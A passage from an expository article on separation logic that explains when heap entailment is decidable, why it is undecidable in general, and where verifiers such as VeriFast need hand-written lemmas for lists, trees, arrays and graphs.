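scatter(x) ⇐ ∃y. x ↦ nil * scatter(y)
```

which describes any number of cells with no pointers between them.

**Establishment** requires every variable introduced by "there exists" to be the address of a cell in the structure. In `tll`, l and r are roots of subtrees and z is a leaf. The condition fails for a list whose cells have a second field e that can point anywhere:

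```
llextra(x) ⇐ x ↦ (nil, nil)
llextra(x) ⇐ ∃n, e. x ↦ (n, e) * llextra(n)
```

This definition allows the extra pointers to lead back into the list, where they can form complicated shapes. It looks harmless because C programs often keep lists of pointers to objects that belong to some other part of the program.

A tool can check progress and connectivity quickly by inspecting the rules. Checking establishment is co-NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

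### Why the conditions help

The decidability proof depends on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. The definition uses overlapping groups of nodes that cover the graph and are arranged in a tree. Both ends of every edge must lie together in some group, and the groups that contain a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that size smallest.

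A tree has treewidth 1, because groups of a node and its parent are enough. A ring has treewidth 2. A square grid with n rows has treewidth n, so the treewidth of grids has no upper limit. If treewidth is limited across a class of heaps, an algorithm can work through any heap in the class piece by piece, holding only a few addresses at a time and a finite summary of what it has covered.

Iosif and colleagues prove that establishment limits the treewidth of a structure to the largest number of variables in any one rule. The second rule for `tll` has seven variables, so even a tree with a million leaves has treewidth at most 7. `llextra` has no such limit, because a list can wind back and forth through the rows of a square grid while the extra pointers link each row to the next.

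Under progress and connectivity, each use of a rule adds one cell, and that cell points to the cells that came next, so the heap can be used to reconstruct how the rules built it. This lets Iosif and colleagues translate the formulas into monadic second-order logic, whose variables stand for addresses and sets of addresses. The translation of A * B states that the heap splits into two disjoint sets, with A true of one and B true of the other. Unlike symbolic heaps, monadic second-order logic has negation, so it can express that some heap satisfies A but not B. A classical theorem provides an algorithm that decides whether such a counterexample exists among heaps of bounded treewidth.

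### The cost of a decision

The translation into monadic second-order logic is impractical because it makes the running time grow by several nested exponentials. In 2019 Katelaan, Matheja and Zuleger published an algorithm that works on the heaps directly and takes double exponential time. Their implementation, Harrsh, performed well in experiments.

Pagel, Matheja and Zuleger (2020) report in *Complete Entailment Checking for Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions* that the published algorithm was incomplete, meaning that it could reject true entailments. They repaired it while keeping it within double exponential time. Neither peer review nor a successful set of experiments had revealed the mistake.

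No algorithm for the whole class can be fundamentally faster than double exponential time. Echenim, Iosif and Peltier (2020), in *Entailment Checking in Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions is 2-EXPTIME-hard*, proved that the problem is as hard as any solvable in double exponential time, even when each side of the entailment is a single predicate. Their proof encodes the runs of an alternating Turing machine, an idealised computer that can branch at each step. At some branches every continuation must succeed, and at others one is enough, so a complete run forms a tree, which heap predicates can describe. The lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, as arguments from NP-completeness usually do.

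Double exponential growth becomes hopeless at very small sizes. If an algorithm needs 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps on an input of size n, a machine that performs a billion steps per second takes this long:

| n | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | less than a microsecond |
| 4 | 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

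An input's size includes its predicate definitions, so realistic inputs are much larger than 7. But the table describes worst cases, and the hard instances in the lower-bound proof encode Turing machines, which don't look much like the data structures in ordinary code. Harrsh's experimental results would be impossible if typical entailments were as hard as the worst cases in the table.

Narrower classes come with better guarantees. Iosif, Rogalewicz and Vojnar identified a class of mostly tree-like structures for which a single exponential is enough, by turning entailment into a question about tree automata, simple machines that read trees. The 2025 paper by Echenim and Peltier gets down to polynomial time. Each of their predicates must allocate exactly one of its parameters, the number of parameters must stay below a fixed limit, and two rules for the same predicate must never fit the same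 cell. Their example mixes lists and trees:

```
P(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ (list, u) * P(u, y)
P(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ (tree, u, v) * P(u, y) * P(v, y)
P(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ (loop, y)
P(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ ()
```

The tag in each cell determines which rule applies, so the algorithm has no alternatives to explore. Programmers often define data types this way already. The restrictions exclude some common structures. A doubly linked list that runs to its end is in the class, but a segment between two given cells is not, because a predicate for it has to allocate both ends. Echenim and Peltier also prove that the problem becomes intractable if any of the restrictions is relaxed. For instance, their algorithm takes exponential time without the limit on parameters.

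### Larger decidable classes

The three conditions are sufficient for an algorithm to exist, but not all of them are necessary. A counterexample to A ⊨ B has to satisfy A, so the restrictions are needed mainly on the heaps that A describes. *Unifying Decidable Entailments in Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions* (2020) shows that entailment remains decidable in double exponential time when only the predicates on the left side satisfy establishment. Relaxing connectivity in the same way makes entailment undecidable. *Decidable Entailments in Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions* (2020) replaces establishment with a restriction on equalities and disequalities. The resulting class is decidable even though it contains heaps of unlimited treewidth, so limited treewidth is not necessary for decidability.

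Researchers have also extended the language of formulas. Symbolic heaps have no negation, and they lack the magic wand, an operator written A −* B. This formula is true of a heap if adding any separate heap that satisfies A produces a heap that satisfies B. The wand is useful for reasoning backwards through a program. To make sure that the write [x] := 4 ends in a state satisfying Q, it is enough to start from

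x ↦ − * (x ↦ 4 −* Q).

The heap must contain a cell at x, and adding a cell at x with contents 4 to the rest of the heap must make Q true.

*Beyond Symbolic Heaps* (Pagel and Zuleger, 2020) allows negation and the wand if they are guarded. A guarded negation has the form A ∧ ¬B, and a guarded wand has the form A ∧ (B −* C). The guard A is needed because ¬B alone is true of almost every heap, including the grids that make entailment undecidable. With guards, and with predicates that satisfy the three conditions, entailment is still decidable in double exponential time. If either operator may appear unguarded, entailment is undecidable. *A Decision Procedure for Guarded Separation Logic* describes the algorithm in full.

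One of the queries in *Beyond Symbolic Heaps* shows why it helps to have a machine decide such things. In slightly different notation, it is

(ls⁺(x, y) ∧ (even(y, nil) −* odd(x, nil))) ∧ ¬(x ↦ y) ⊨ odd(x, y),

where even and odd describe nonempty lists of even and odd length. If adding any even list at y produces an odd list from x to nil, then the part from x to y should be odd. This reasoning overlooks the case y = nil. No nonempty list can start at nil, so there is nothing to add and the wand formula is true by default. A two-cell list from x to nil then satisfies the left side but not the right, and the entailment is false. It becomes true with the extra condition that y is neither nil nor already in the heap.

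Pagel and Zuleger (2020), in *Strong-Separation Logic*, give the separating conjunction `*` a stricter meaning, which keeps a logic with list segments and an unrestricted magic wand decidable. They argue that the changed logic still supports symbolic execution and abduction. For built-in lists with guarded negation, *Deciding Boolean Separation Logic via Small Models* looks for small counterexamples. It bounds the list sizes that need to be considered and passes the resulting finite problem to an SMT solver.

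### Cyclic proof

Many useful predicates belong to none of these classes. A verifier can still search for proofs about them, but it may not find one. The proofs usually need induction because the predicates describe structures of any size, and cyclic proof is one way to automate that induction. The prover unfolds predicates and removes matching parts from both sides of the entailment. If it reaches a claim that matches an earlier one except for variable names, it links back to the earlier claim instead of starting over.

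The joining of two ls⁺ segments has a short cyclic proof:

```
(1)  ls⁺(x, y) * ls⁺(y, z)  ⊨  ls⁺(x, z)

     unfold ls⁺(x, y), one cell:
(2)  x ↦ y * ls⁺(y, z)  ⊨  ls⁺(x, z)
     true by the definition of ls⁺

     unfold ls⁺(x, y), more than one cell:
(3)  x ↦ u * ls⁺(u, y) * ls⁺(y, z)  ⊨  ls⁺(x, z)
     unfold the right side:
(4)  x ↦ u * ls⁺(u, y) * ls⁺(y, z)  ⊨  x ↦ u * ls⁺(u, z)
     remove x ↦ u from both sides:
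(5)  ls⁺(u, y) * ls⁺(y, z)  ⊨  ls⁺(u, z)
     the same as (1), with u in place of x
```

This argument is valid, although it looks circular, because line 5 concerns a shorter list. If line 1 were false, it would have a counterexample with the fewest possible cells. That counterexample can't fall under line 2, which is true, so it falls under line 3. Removing the cell at x then gives a counterexample with one cell fewer, which is a contradiction. A prover must therefore check that every infinite path through a proof's loops keeps unfolding predicates on the left side, because otherwise it could prove any claim by assuming it.

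For the acyclic ls, the same attempt stops at line 4, because unfolding the right side requires x ≠ z and the left side doesn't guarantee it. The entailment is false, so the proof should fail. If both sides also contain z ↦ w, the * guarantees x ≠ z and the proof succeeds.

Cyclic proof is sound for any inductive predicates, whether or not they belong to a decidable class, but its completeness depends on the class. Echenim and Peltier's polynomial-time algorithm searches for cyclic proofs with a strategy that always finds one if the entailment is true. *An Entailment Checker for Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions* presents Inductor, a tool whose cyclic proof system is complete under certain restrictions on the definitions. Guarantees are weaker when the formulas also describe data. *A Proof Procedure For Separation Logic With Inductive Definitions and Theory Reasoning* (2022) combines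 predicates of limited treewidth with theories about data and shows that every true entailment has a proof tree, but the tree can be infinite, so the procedure may never finish.

Some verifiers fold and unfold definitions without linking back to earlier claims. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Elad, Murali and Shoham (2025) show that, for formulas without quantifiers or data, this simpler method proves exactly the entailments that are true in a weaker logic they define. In that logic, heaps may be infinite and a predicate may have any meaning consistent with its rules. *FO-Complete Program Verification for Heap Logics* (2026) likewise aims for completeness rather than an algorithm that always halts. *Encoding Peano Arithmetic in a Minimal Fragment of Separation Logic* (2025) encodes arithmetic in a very small part of the logic, which shows how little room there is for algorithms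 that always halt.

Folding and unfolding cannot prove that a list segment from x to y, joined to one from y to z, forms a segment from x to z. In the weaker logic, an infinite chain of cells that starts at x and never reaches y may still count as ls⁺(x, y), because the rest of the chain after each cell also counts as a segment ending at y. The logic does not require the chain to count as a segment ending at z as well, so the entailment fails. Elad and colleagues call such a structure a rogue model. Real heaps are finite, but a method that only folds and unfolds cannot exclude the rogue model.

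Elad and colleagues built a tool that searches for both proofs and rogue models, and ran it on more than 700 entailments from an existing benchmark. It found rogue models for many of them. When a proof fails, a rogue model can point to the missing fact. Here the missing fact is that two segments join into one. Once the user states this as a lemma and proves it by induction, the verifier can apply it where needed.

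## Why can no algorithm decide every heap entailment?

Adding lemmas to a prover cannot make it decide every entailment. Programmers can define their own predicates, including ones that describe lists whose contents follow the rules of a grammar. Checking whether one such predicate entails another is as hard as comparing two grammars, which no algorithm can do in every case.

### Words stored as lists

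A context-free grammar is a set of rules for generating words. In the following example, capitals stand for parts still to be generated and small letters belong to the finished word:

```
S → aSB
S → aB
B → b
```

The first rule turns S into aSB. The second replaces the S in the middle to give aaBB, and the third, used twice, gives aabb. The grammar generates ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always with as many b's as a's. Each rule produces exactly one small letter, at the start, so no rule produces the empty word. An algorithm can rewrite any context-free grammar in this form, called Greibach normal form, without losing any word except the empty one.

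A linked list can store a word, with one letter per cell. This heap stores aabb:

```
address 1 holds (a, 2)
address 2 holds (a, 3)
address 3 holds (b, 4)
address 4 holds (b, nil)
```

Here a and b are variables with different values, and it doesn't matter what the values are. Each capital of the grammar becomes a predicate, and each rule of the grammar becomes a rule of its definition:

```
S(x, y) ⇐ ∃u, v. x ↦ (a, u) * S(u, v) * B(v, y)
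S(x, y) ⇐ ∃u. x ↦ (a, u) * B(u, y)
B(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ (b, y)
```

In general, A → aBC becomes

A(x, y) ⇐ ∃u, v. x ↦ (a, u) * B(u, v) * C(v, y).

The list starts with a cell for the letter a. The segment from u to v then spells a word generated from B, and the segment from v to y spells a word generated from C. The example heap satisfies S(x, nil) with x = 1. Applying the first rule with u = 2 and v = 4 assigns the two middle cells to S and the last cell to B. The second rule then covers the two middle cells.

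A heap satisfies S(x, y) exactly when it is a list from x to y whose letters spell a word that the grammar generates from S.

### From entailment to grammars

Take two grammars that start from P and Q, translate both, and consider the entailment

a ≠ b ∧ P(x, y) ⊨ Q(x, y).

Suppose the second grammar generates every word that the first one does. Any heap that satisfies the left side spells a word that P generates. Q also generates that word, so the heap satisfies the right side and the entailment is true.

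Now suppose that some word comes from P but not from Q. A heap that stores this word in a list at fresh addresses satisfies the left side. Because a and b differ, the list spells only that word, so the heap doesn't satisfy the right side and the entailment is false.

An algorithm for entailment would therefore decide whether one context-free grammar generates all the words of another. No algorithm can do this, even when P is a simple grammar that generates every nonempty word of a's and b's. In that case, the entailment is true exactly when Q also generates all of these words. *Unifying Decidable Entailments in Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions* uses this special case in its proof.

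Heap entailment is undecidable in general because the halting problem can be reduced to it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. If one existed, a program could apply it to itself and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted, making the prediction wrong.

To connect machines with grammars, write down a machine's run as one long word, made up of a snapshot of its memory, a separator, the next snapshot and so on, until it halts. Then build a grammar that generates every word that is not such a record. A word can fail to be a record because it begins with the wrong snapshot, because it doesn't end with a halting one, or because it contains a step that the machine would not take. To generate the words with a wrong step, the grammar needs only one place where a snapshot and its successor disagree. It has to match a position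 in one snapshot with the same position in the next, which takes the same kind of counting as matching a's with b's. If the machine never halts, there is no record to leave out, and the grammar generates every word. If it does halt, the grammar misses one. (A snapshot needs more than two symbols, but short strings of a's and b's can encode them.)

Entailment is hard to decide because it requires comparing two descriptions. It is easy to tell whether a single grammar generates any words. Similarly, Pagel and Zuleger recall that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether any heap satisfies a given symbolic heap, whatever predicates it uses.

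### What connectivity prevents

The translated rules meet two of the three conditions that make entailment decidable. Each rule adds exactly one cell, as progress requires. No predicate describes an empty list, so u and v are always addresses of cells, as establishment requires. The rules fail the third condition, connectivity, which requires each new cell to point to the start of every substructure. In the rule for A → aBC, the cell at x points to u, where B's part begins, but not to v, where C's part begins.

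A third field would repair the rule:

A(x, y) ⇐ ∃u, v. x ↦ (a, u, v) * B(u, v) * C(v, y).

Entailment is now decidable, but it depends on how the grammar generated each word as well as on the word itself, because the heap records both. For example, the rules S → aS and S → a generate every nonempty word of a's, so adding S → aSS generates no new words. With the third field, the extra rule still produces new heaps, so the larger definition doesn't entail the smaller one. Without the field, the heap holds only the finished word, and an algorithm has to consider every way the second grammar might have produced it.

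Regular grammars keep all three conditions without an extra field. Their rules have the form A → aB or A → a, which become

```
A(x, y) ⇐ ∃u. x ↦ (a, u) * B(u, y)
A(x, y) ⇐ x ↦ (a, y)
```

An algorithm can compare two regular grammars by building words letter by letter, keeping track of the capital that the first grammar has reached and the set of capitals that the second might have reached. There are finitely many combinations, so the search for a word that the first grammar can finish and the second cannot must end. Iosif and Serban (2018), in *A Complete Cyclic Proof System for Inductive Entailments in First Order Logic*, base a proof system on a similar search over trees. They also carry out a grammar reduction for recursive definitions in ordinary first-order logic, which shows that recursion is enough to cause the problem even without a heap.

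Decidability depends on which side of the entailment is connected. The predicate for "every nonempty word" comes from a regular grammar, so the left side is connected in the special case above, yet the entailment is still undecidable. *Unifying Decidable Entailments* also proves that if the right side is connected and every disequality in its rules involves a variable from the left side of the entailment, the left side needs to satisfy only progress for the entailment to be decidable.

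### Other proofs of undecidability

In 2014 Antonopoulos, Gorogiannis and colleagues, in *Foundations for Decision Problems in Separation Logic with General Inductive Predicates*, used a puzzle instead of a grammar. The Post correspondence problem gives the player a set of tiles, each with an upper and a lower word. The player may use each tile as often as needed and tries to lay a row in which the upper words, read together, match the lower words. With the tiles

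```
0       10
01      0
```

the row shown is already a solution, since both lines read 010. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

One predicate describes every pair of lists that the tiles can produce, with the upper words starting at x and the lower words at y. Another describes every pair of lists that are empty, differ at some position or have different lengths, and so are not a solution. The first predicate entails the second exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The rules for these predicates add several cells at once, so the proof does not cover rules that meet the progress condition.

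Later results removed one condition at a time. Echenim, Iosif and Peltier (2021), in *Entailment is undecidable for symbolic heap separation logic formulæ*, proved that entailment is undecidable with progress and connectivity but without establishment. Algorithms can still handle some lists with stray pointers, because a restriction on equalities and disequalities can replace establishment. *Decidable Entailments in Separation Logic with Inductive Definitions* gives the example of a list whose cells may point to any object except one fixed object c. The paper's algorithm can decide the entailment for joining two such lists.

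Data can make entailment undecidable even when all three conditions hold. In *Two Results on Separation Logic With Theory Reasoning*, Echenim and Peltier (2022) allow the rules to compare values as well as describe shapes, as a definition of a sorted list must. They prove that either ≤ on the natural numbers or the relation "y is the number after x" is enough to make entailment undecidable. Their proof again uses the tile puzzle, but stores both lines in a single list. Each cell records which letter of which tile each line has reached, and the rules allow only pairs of equal letters. Both lines must also use the same tiles in the same order, which the shape alone cannot guarantee, since entailment without the comparisons is decidable.

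Unguarded operators have a similar effect. As the previous section mentioned, Pagel and Zuleger proved that negation and the magic wand need guards. Their proof represents a word by a tree with linked leaves, much like `tll`. The leaves hold the letters and the tree above them shows how the grammar generated the word, so the definitions satisfy all three conditions. For two grammars they consider the formula

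(S₁(r, x, y) * true) ∧ (S₂(s, x, y) * true).

Each half describes a tree and uses the formula true to allow anything in the rest of memory. Two trees with different roots r and s can therefore share the same row of leaves, from x to y. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the two grammars generate a common word, and whether they do is also undecidable. Guarded formulas cannot express true, but it can be written with unguarded negation as ¬(emp ∧ ¬emp) or with an unguarded wand as x ≠ x −* emp. The wand formula holds for every heap because no heap satisfies x ≠ x.

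Entailment can remain decidable even when structures share cells. In *The Entailment Problem for Separation Logic with Overlaid Structures*, Bueri, Peltier and colleagues (2026) prove this for records that belong to several structures at once, provided that each structure uses its own pointer field, the definitions satisfy the three conditions and the left side has no negation. For example, a program might keep a list of ongoing tasks and a list of waiting ones, and link all the same records into a third list of every task. In the undecidable case, the two trees follow the same pointers from leaf to leaf, so they must represent the same word. With separate fields, the order of the cells in one list does not constrain their order in another.

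### Why every sound proof system misses something

An undecidable problem may still have a procedure that confirms every "yes". In first-order logic, for example, every valid formula has a proof, so a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one. Separation logic with inductive predicates has no such procedure for true entailments, because it has one for false entailments and having both would make entailment decidable.

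If A does not entail B, some finite heap satisfies A but not B. A computer can find such a heap by trying all heaps in order of size and checking each against both formulas. *Model Checking for Symbolic-Heap Separation Logic with Inductive Predicates*, by Brotherston, Gorogiannis and colleagues, shows that a computer can perform these checks.

Checking a heap against a formula by unfolding the formula and looking for matching pieces may never end. With the rule P(x, y) ⇐ ∃z. P(x, z) * P(z, y), for example, one of the two parts may be empty, so the other is the whole heap again and the task is no smaller. Brotherston and colleagues' algorithm instead collects the parts of the heap that satisfy some predicate, uses these to find more, and stops when it finds nothing new.

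A variable introduced by "there exists" could take infinitely many values. But values that are neither in the heap nor assigned to the formula's variables are interchangeable, so the algorithm needs only as many of them as there are variables in the largest rule. The check takes exponential time in the worst case and polynomial time under some natural restrictions on the rules.

The search for a counterexample succeeds whenever an entailment is false. If another procedure could confirm every true entailment, a computer could decide any entailment by alternating steps of the two until one succeeded. No algorithm can decide every entailment, so no such procedure exists.

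A sound proof system whose proofs a program can check also can't prove every true entailment. If it could, a program could confirm any true entailment by trying every possible text in order of length until it found a proof. Iosif and Serban point out that a complete system of finite proofs would make entailment decidable. This is why the complete proof systems in the previous section cover only restricted definitions or allow infinite proofs.

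When looking for counterexamples to entailments between Smallfoot's list formulas, it is enough to consider segments of at most two cells. For arbitrary predicates, undecidability means that no program can calculate such a limit from the length of the formulas. If one could, an algorithm could decide every entailment by checking all heaps up to the limit. So a long search that finds no counterexample does not by itself prove the entailment.

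### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument applies only to finite proofs that a program can check, so it doesn't cover the infinite proof trees in *A Proof Procedure For Separation Logic With Inductive Definitions and Theory Reasoning*.

The undecidability result also assumes that heaps are finite but have no maximum size. If a program may use only a fixed amount of memory, or a proof covers only inputs up to some size, an algorithm can in principle try every case. Real computers have finite memory, but trying every state is not a practical alternative to a proof, because even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

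The result depends on what counts as a heap. Elad and colleagues trace the incompleteness of separation logic to several sources, including the magic wand, the restriction to finite heaps, the exact meaning of recursive definitions and the use of ordinary numbers as data. Their weaker logic drops the wand and relaxes the other three, but it is still incomplete. The remaining source is the separating conjunction, because P * Q is false only if every way of splitting the heap fails. They therefore consider formulas for which only finitely many parts of a heap need to be tried. For these, every entailment that is true in the weaker logic has a proof, although entailment remains undecidable. The drawback is that the weaker logic allows rogue models like the one that blocked the joining of two lists.

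The argument also covers AI provers, because they run on computers. Suppose an AI prover never accepts a false entailment. Another program could list everything the prover would ever accept by running it on all entailments in parallel, trying every random choice if the prover samples its answers. The list would contain only true entailments, but no program can list all of those, so the prover must miss some.

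A more capable model, more computing time or additional axioms can all extend the list of entailments a prover can prove, and the argument doesn't limit by how much. Every true entailment can be proved by some sound prover, because anyone who knows that the entailment is true can add it to a sound prover as an axiom. The enlarged prover is still sound, but it still misses other true entailments.

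### What incompleteness costs a verifier

If a program can misuse memory when it starts in a state that satisfies its precondition, at least one of the entailments its proof requires is false, whichever invariants are chosen. A sound prover will not accept a false entailment, so even an incomplete one never accepts an unsafe program.

An incomplete prover can reject a safe program even if the invariants are right. Elad and colleagues write that provers fail on true entailments from practical verification, and that users often cannot tell such a failure from a false entailment. The difference matters because a false entailment means that the code or an annotation needs to change, while a true one that the prover missed may need only a lemma or a different definition of the same data structure.

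If an entailment is false, a search for counterexamples will eventually find one. If it is true, the search never ends, and no amount of waiting tells the user whether the entailment holds. Users can safely add lemmas by trial and error, provided that the verifier requires a proof of each one. An unproved lemma is an axiom, and a false axiom can make the verifier accept an unsafe program.

### Undecidability in the program itself

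Even if entailment were easy, an older obstacle to automatic verification would remain. We can add two `free(x)` lines to the end of any memory-safe program that allocates a block x and then does some computation. The new program commits a double free if the computation halts, and is memory-safe if it doesn't. An algorithm that decided memory safety for all programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

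A short program can turn a question of pure mathematics into one of memory safety. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If n can grow without limit, the following code is memory-safe exactly when the conjecture is true:

```
x = malloc(8);
n = 4;
while (is_sum_of_two_primes(n)) {
    n = n + 2;
}
free(x);
free(x);
```

As with entailment, a search can always confirm a negative answer but not always a positive one. If a program is unsafe, running it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually expose the fault, but no amount of running can show that a program is safe.

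This obstacle also limits a verifier's search for loop invariants. Suppose that invariants come from a language simple enough for the verifier to check every candidate automatically. If every safe program had a suitable invariant in that language, an algorithm could try each candidate in turn while also running the program in search of a fault. One of the two searches would have to succeed, so memory safety would be decidable, which it is not. So for any such language, some safe programs have no suitable invariant in it for a person or an AI system to find.

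The earlier loop that walks down two lists of equal length, testing only the first, is a small example. Its invariant has to cover lists of every length, so no finite set of formulas made of cells and list segments can serve as the invariant. Any formula in the set that describes a sufficiently long pair must use a segment somewhere in the first list. Making that segment one cell longer gives a heap that still satisfies the formula, but the loop then runs off the end of the second list.

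Predicates that record length would help here, but the general argument limits this approach too. If a language can express a suitable invariant for every safe program, no algorithm can check all the candidate invariants.

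## Where do automatic checkers stop on ordinary programs?

The C function `append_tail` adds a node to the end of a linked list. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, print a version that VeriFast accepts. It has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of annotation. The core of the function, without the annotations, is

```
curr = head;
while (curr->next != NULL) {
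    curr = curr->next;
}
curr->next = new_node;
```

The loop invariant divides the list into the part behind `curr`, the cell at `curr` and the part ahead:

curr ≠ nil ∧ (ls(head, curr) * curr ↦ (v, n) * ls(n, nil)).

When `curr` moves forward, the cell it leaves has to join the segment behind it. VeriFast needs four commands for this step. They create an empty segment, fold the cell into a segment of length one, apply a lemma that joins this segment to the one behind it, and unfold the segment ahead to expose the next cell. The C code also contains an extra variable that only these commands use.

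The programmer also has to state and prove the lemma:

ls(x, y) * ls(y, z) * ls(z, nil) ⊨ ls(x, z) * ls(z, nil).

Acyclic list segments from x to y and from y to z can be joined only if z lies outside the first, which the list from z to nil guarantees. The proof is a recursive procedure that unfolds ls(x, y) and returns if x = y. Otherwise, it removes the cell at x, calls itself on the shorter segment, unfolds ls(z, nil) to establish x ≠ z, and folds the cell at x back into the segment.

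`append_tail` is typical in this respect. Fan and colleagues' 60 verified C programs average 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specifications and other annotations.

### Why VeriFast needs the lemma

Berdine, Calcagno and O'Hearn's algorithm from 2004 can decide whether two list segments join into one. Le and Le describe how Smallfoot uses a built-in lemma for lists that end in nil. Smallfoot can have such a lemma because its definition of a list is also built in. In VeriFast the programmer defines the list. The definition used in `append_tail` includes, for each cell, an integer and a token recording that `malloc` allocated the cell.

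VeriFast accepts almost any definition, so it has no procedure tailored to this one. It sends facts about data to an SMT solver and opens or closes predicates mostly on command. It can infer some of these steps, such as the last fold in `append_tail`, but not all. More automatic folding wouldn't prove the lemma, because the proof needs induction.

VeriFast's developers could add a decision procedure for entailments about common kinds of list. But at a function call, a verifier must both decide whether an entailment holds and find the frame, which is the memory the call doesn't need. Le and Le point to evidence that provers like Smallfoot's can be extended to find missing memory and frames together. They write that nobody knows how to do the same with decision procedures that translate the entailment into another kind of problem, such as a question about automata.

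*QCP* (2025) presents another verifier for C. The user supplies rules for each predicate, and the tool applies them automatically and generates a proof of every step. The user still has to think of the rule for joining lists, but doesn't have to invoke it on each pass through a loop.

### Sorted and balanced structures

Programs often leave out a null test because the data makes it unnecessary. This loop searches a sorted list for the first value that is at least k:

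```
while (p->val < k) {
    p = p->next;
}
```

The loop is safe if the last value in the list is at least k. Programmers can ensure this by ending the list with a cell that holds the largest possible integer. But ls(p, nil) describes only the list's shape, so a verifier using it cannot rule out a null dereference.

Le and Le define a predicate that records enough about the values. In slightly different notation, it is

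```
sorted(x, y, m, M) ⇐ x = y ∧ m = M ∧ emp
sorted(x, y, m, M) ⇐ ∃u, v. x ≠ y ∧ m ≤ v
                     ∧ (x ↦ (v, u) * sorted(u, y, v, M))
```

In a nonempty list, m is a lower bound on the values and M is the last value. Suppose the heap ahead of the loop satisfies sorted(p, nil, m, M) with m < k ≤ M. The list can't be empty, because then m would equal M, so the program can safely read `p->val`. If that value, v, is less than k, the rest of the list, starting at u, satisfies sorted(u, nil, v, M) with v < k ≤ M, so the same argument works on the next pass.

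Le and Le's algorithm decides entailments between predicates of this kind, including ones for binary search trees. It takes polynomial time if the number of fields in a record has a fixed limit. However, its formulas can compare values but not add them. The definition of an AVL tree, a search tree in which the heights of any two sibling subtrees differ by at most one, needs addition:

```
avl(t, h) ⇐ t = nil ∧ h = 0 ∧ emp
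avl(t, h) ⇐ ∃l, r, i, j. h = 1 + max(i, j) ∧ |i − j| ≤ 1
            ∧ (t ↦ (l, r) * avl(l, i) * avl(r, j))
```

Memory safety can depend on these heights. When the left subtree becomes too tall, the rebalancing code reads fields of the left child without checking for null, because a tree of height two or more has a root. This follows from unfolding the tree's definition once. But no algorithm can decide entailment for every definition that uses such arithmetic. Echenim and Peltier proved that entailment is undecidable even when the only arithmetic is adding one.

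### Arrays and pointer arithmetic

If n is a variable, no fixed number of single-cell formulas can describe the block that `malloc(n)` returns. Kimura and Tatsuta (2021), in *Decidability for Entailments of Symbolic Heaps with Arrays*, add a predicate Arr(s, t), which is true of a heap that consists of the cells at addresses s to t. Consider this loop, with one address per array element:

```
a = malloc(n);
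for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
    a[i] = 0;
}
```

If the allocation succeeds, the program has Arr(a, a + n − 1). The write requires i ≤ n − 1, but the loop condition guarantees only i ≤ n, so the check fails and exposes the buffer overflow.

Kimura and Tatsuta's algorithm decides entailments between array formulas by going through every order in which the pieces could lie in memory. For each order, it compares the two sides from the lowest address upwards and turns the comparison into a formula about whole numbers and addition, which a classical algorithm can decide. It requires that the sizes of arrays on the right side not depend on variables introduced by "there exists". A second algorithm covers arrays mixed with singly and doubly linked lists, but only if the formulas don't use "there exists" at all.

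The number of orders in which separate blocks can lie in memory grows quickly with the number of blocks. Ten blocks have 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders. *Deciding Separation Logic with Pointer Arithmetic and Inductive Definitions* (2024) studies the lists inside memory allocators, where the size of each block gives the address of the next. Some entailments in its experiments were hard for its solver. False entailments were easier because the solver only had to find one order of addresses that made the entailment fail.

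Proving that an array access is safe often requires reasoning about more than addition. The index in `image[row * width + col]` contains a product of two variables, and no algorithm can decide all statements about whole numbers that involve both addition and multiplication. The access `table[index[i]]` is safe only if every entry of `index` that the program uses is a valid position in `table`. Expressing this condition requires "for all", which the SMT solver in *QCP* does not support, so the user has to intervene.

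### Shared nodes and graphs

Suppose a program keeps a list of tasks, and each record also points to the task it is waiting for. The statement

```
p->waits_for->priority = 1;
```

is safe if that pointer leads to a task that still exists. Several tasks may be waiting for the same one, so the predicate can't include the target's cell along with each pointer to it. The * would then require a separate copy of the cell for every pointer.

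The predicate `llextra`, which describes a list with extra pointers, avoids this problem but allows those pointers to point to freed memory. The programmer can fix that by adding a parameter for the set of all addresses in the list and requiring every extra pointer to be in that set. The proof then needs one lemma to take the target's cell out of the middle of the list before the write and another to put it back afterward. Freeing a task is even harder, because the proof must show that no other task is waiting for it.

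Definitions like `llextra` violate the establishment condition, so no algorithm handles them all. A programmer whose graph falls outside the decidable special cases has to supply lemmas by hand.

### Trees with parent pointers

A parent pointer also gives a node more than one incoming pointer, but in a regular pattern that a definition can capture:

```
ptree(t, p) ⇐ t = nil ∧ emp
ptree(t, p) ⇐ ∃l, r. t ↦ (l, r, p) * ptree(l, t) * ptree(r, t)
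```

The difficulty comes when a program stops at a node n in the middle of the tree. Unfolding from the root doesn't lead to n in any fixed number of steps, so the proof needs a second predicate for the tree without the subtree at n:

```
rest(n, p, root) ⇐ p = nil ∧ n = root ∧ emp
rest(n, p, root) ⇐ ∃s, g. p ↦ (n, s, g) * ptree(s, p) * rest(p, g, root)
rest(n, p, root) ⇐ ∃s, g. p ↦ (s, n, g) * ptree(s, p) * rest(p, g, root)
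```

Here p is the parent of n, s is the sibling and g is the grandparent. To return the whole tree to its caller, the function must establish

rest(n, p, root) * ptree(n, p) ⊨ ptree(root, nil),

which is the tree version of joining two list segments. It needs induction too. If the definitions treat empty trees separately, they meet the three conditions for decidability, so an algorithm can prove the entailment without a lemma. Such algorithms can take exponential time or worse. Le and Le mention one based on tree automata that handles parent pointers, but VeriFast leaves the lemma to the user.

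### Concurrency
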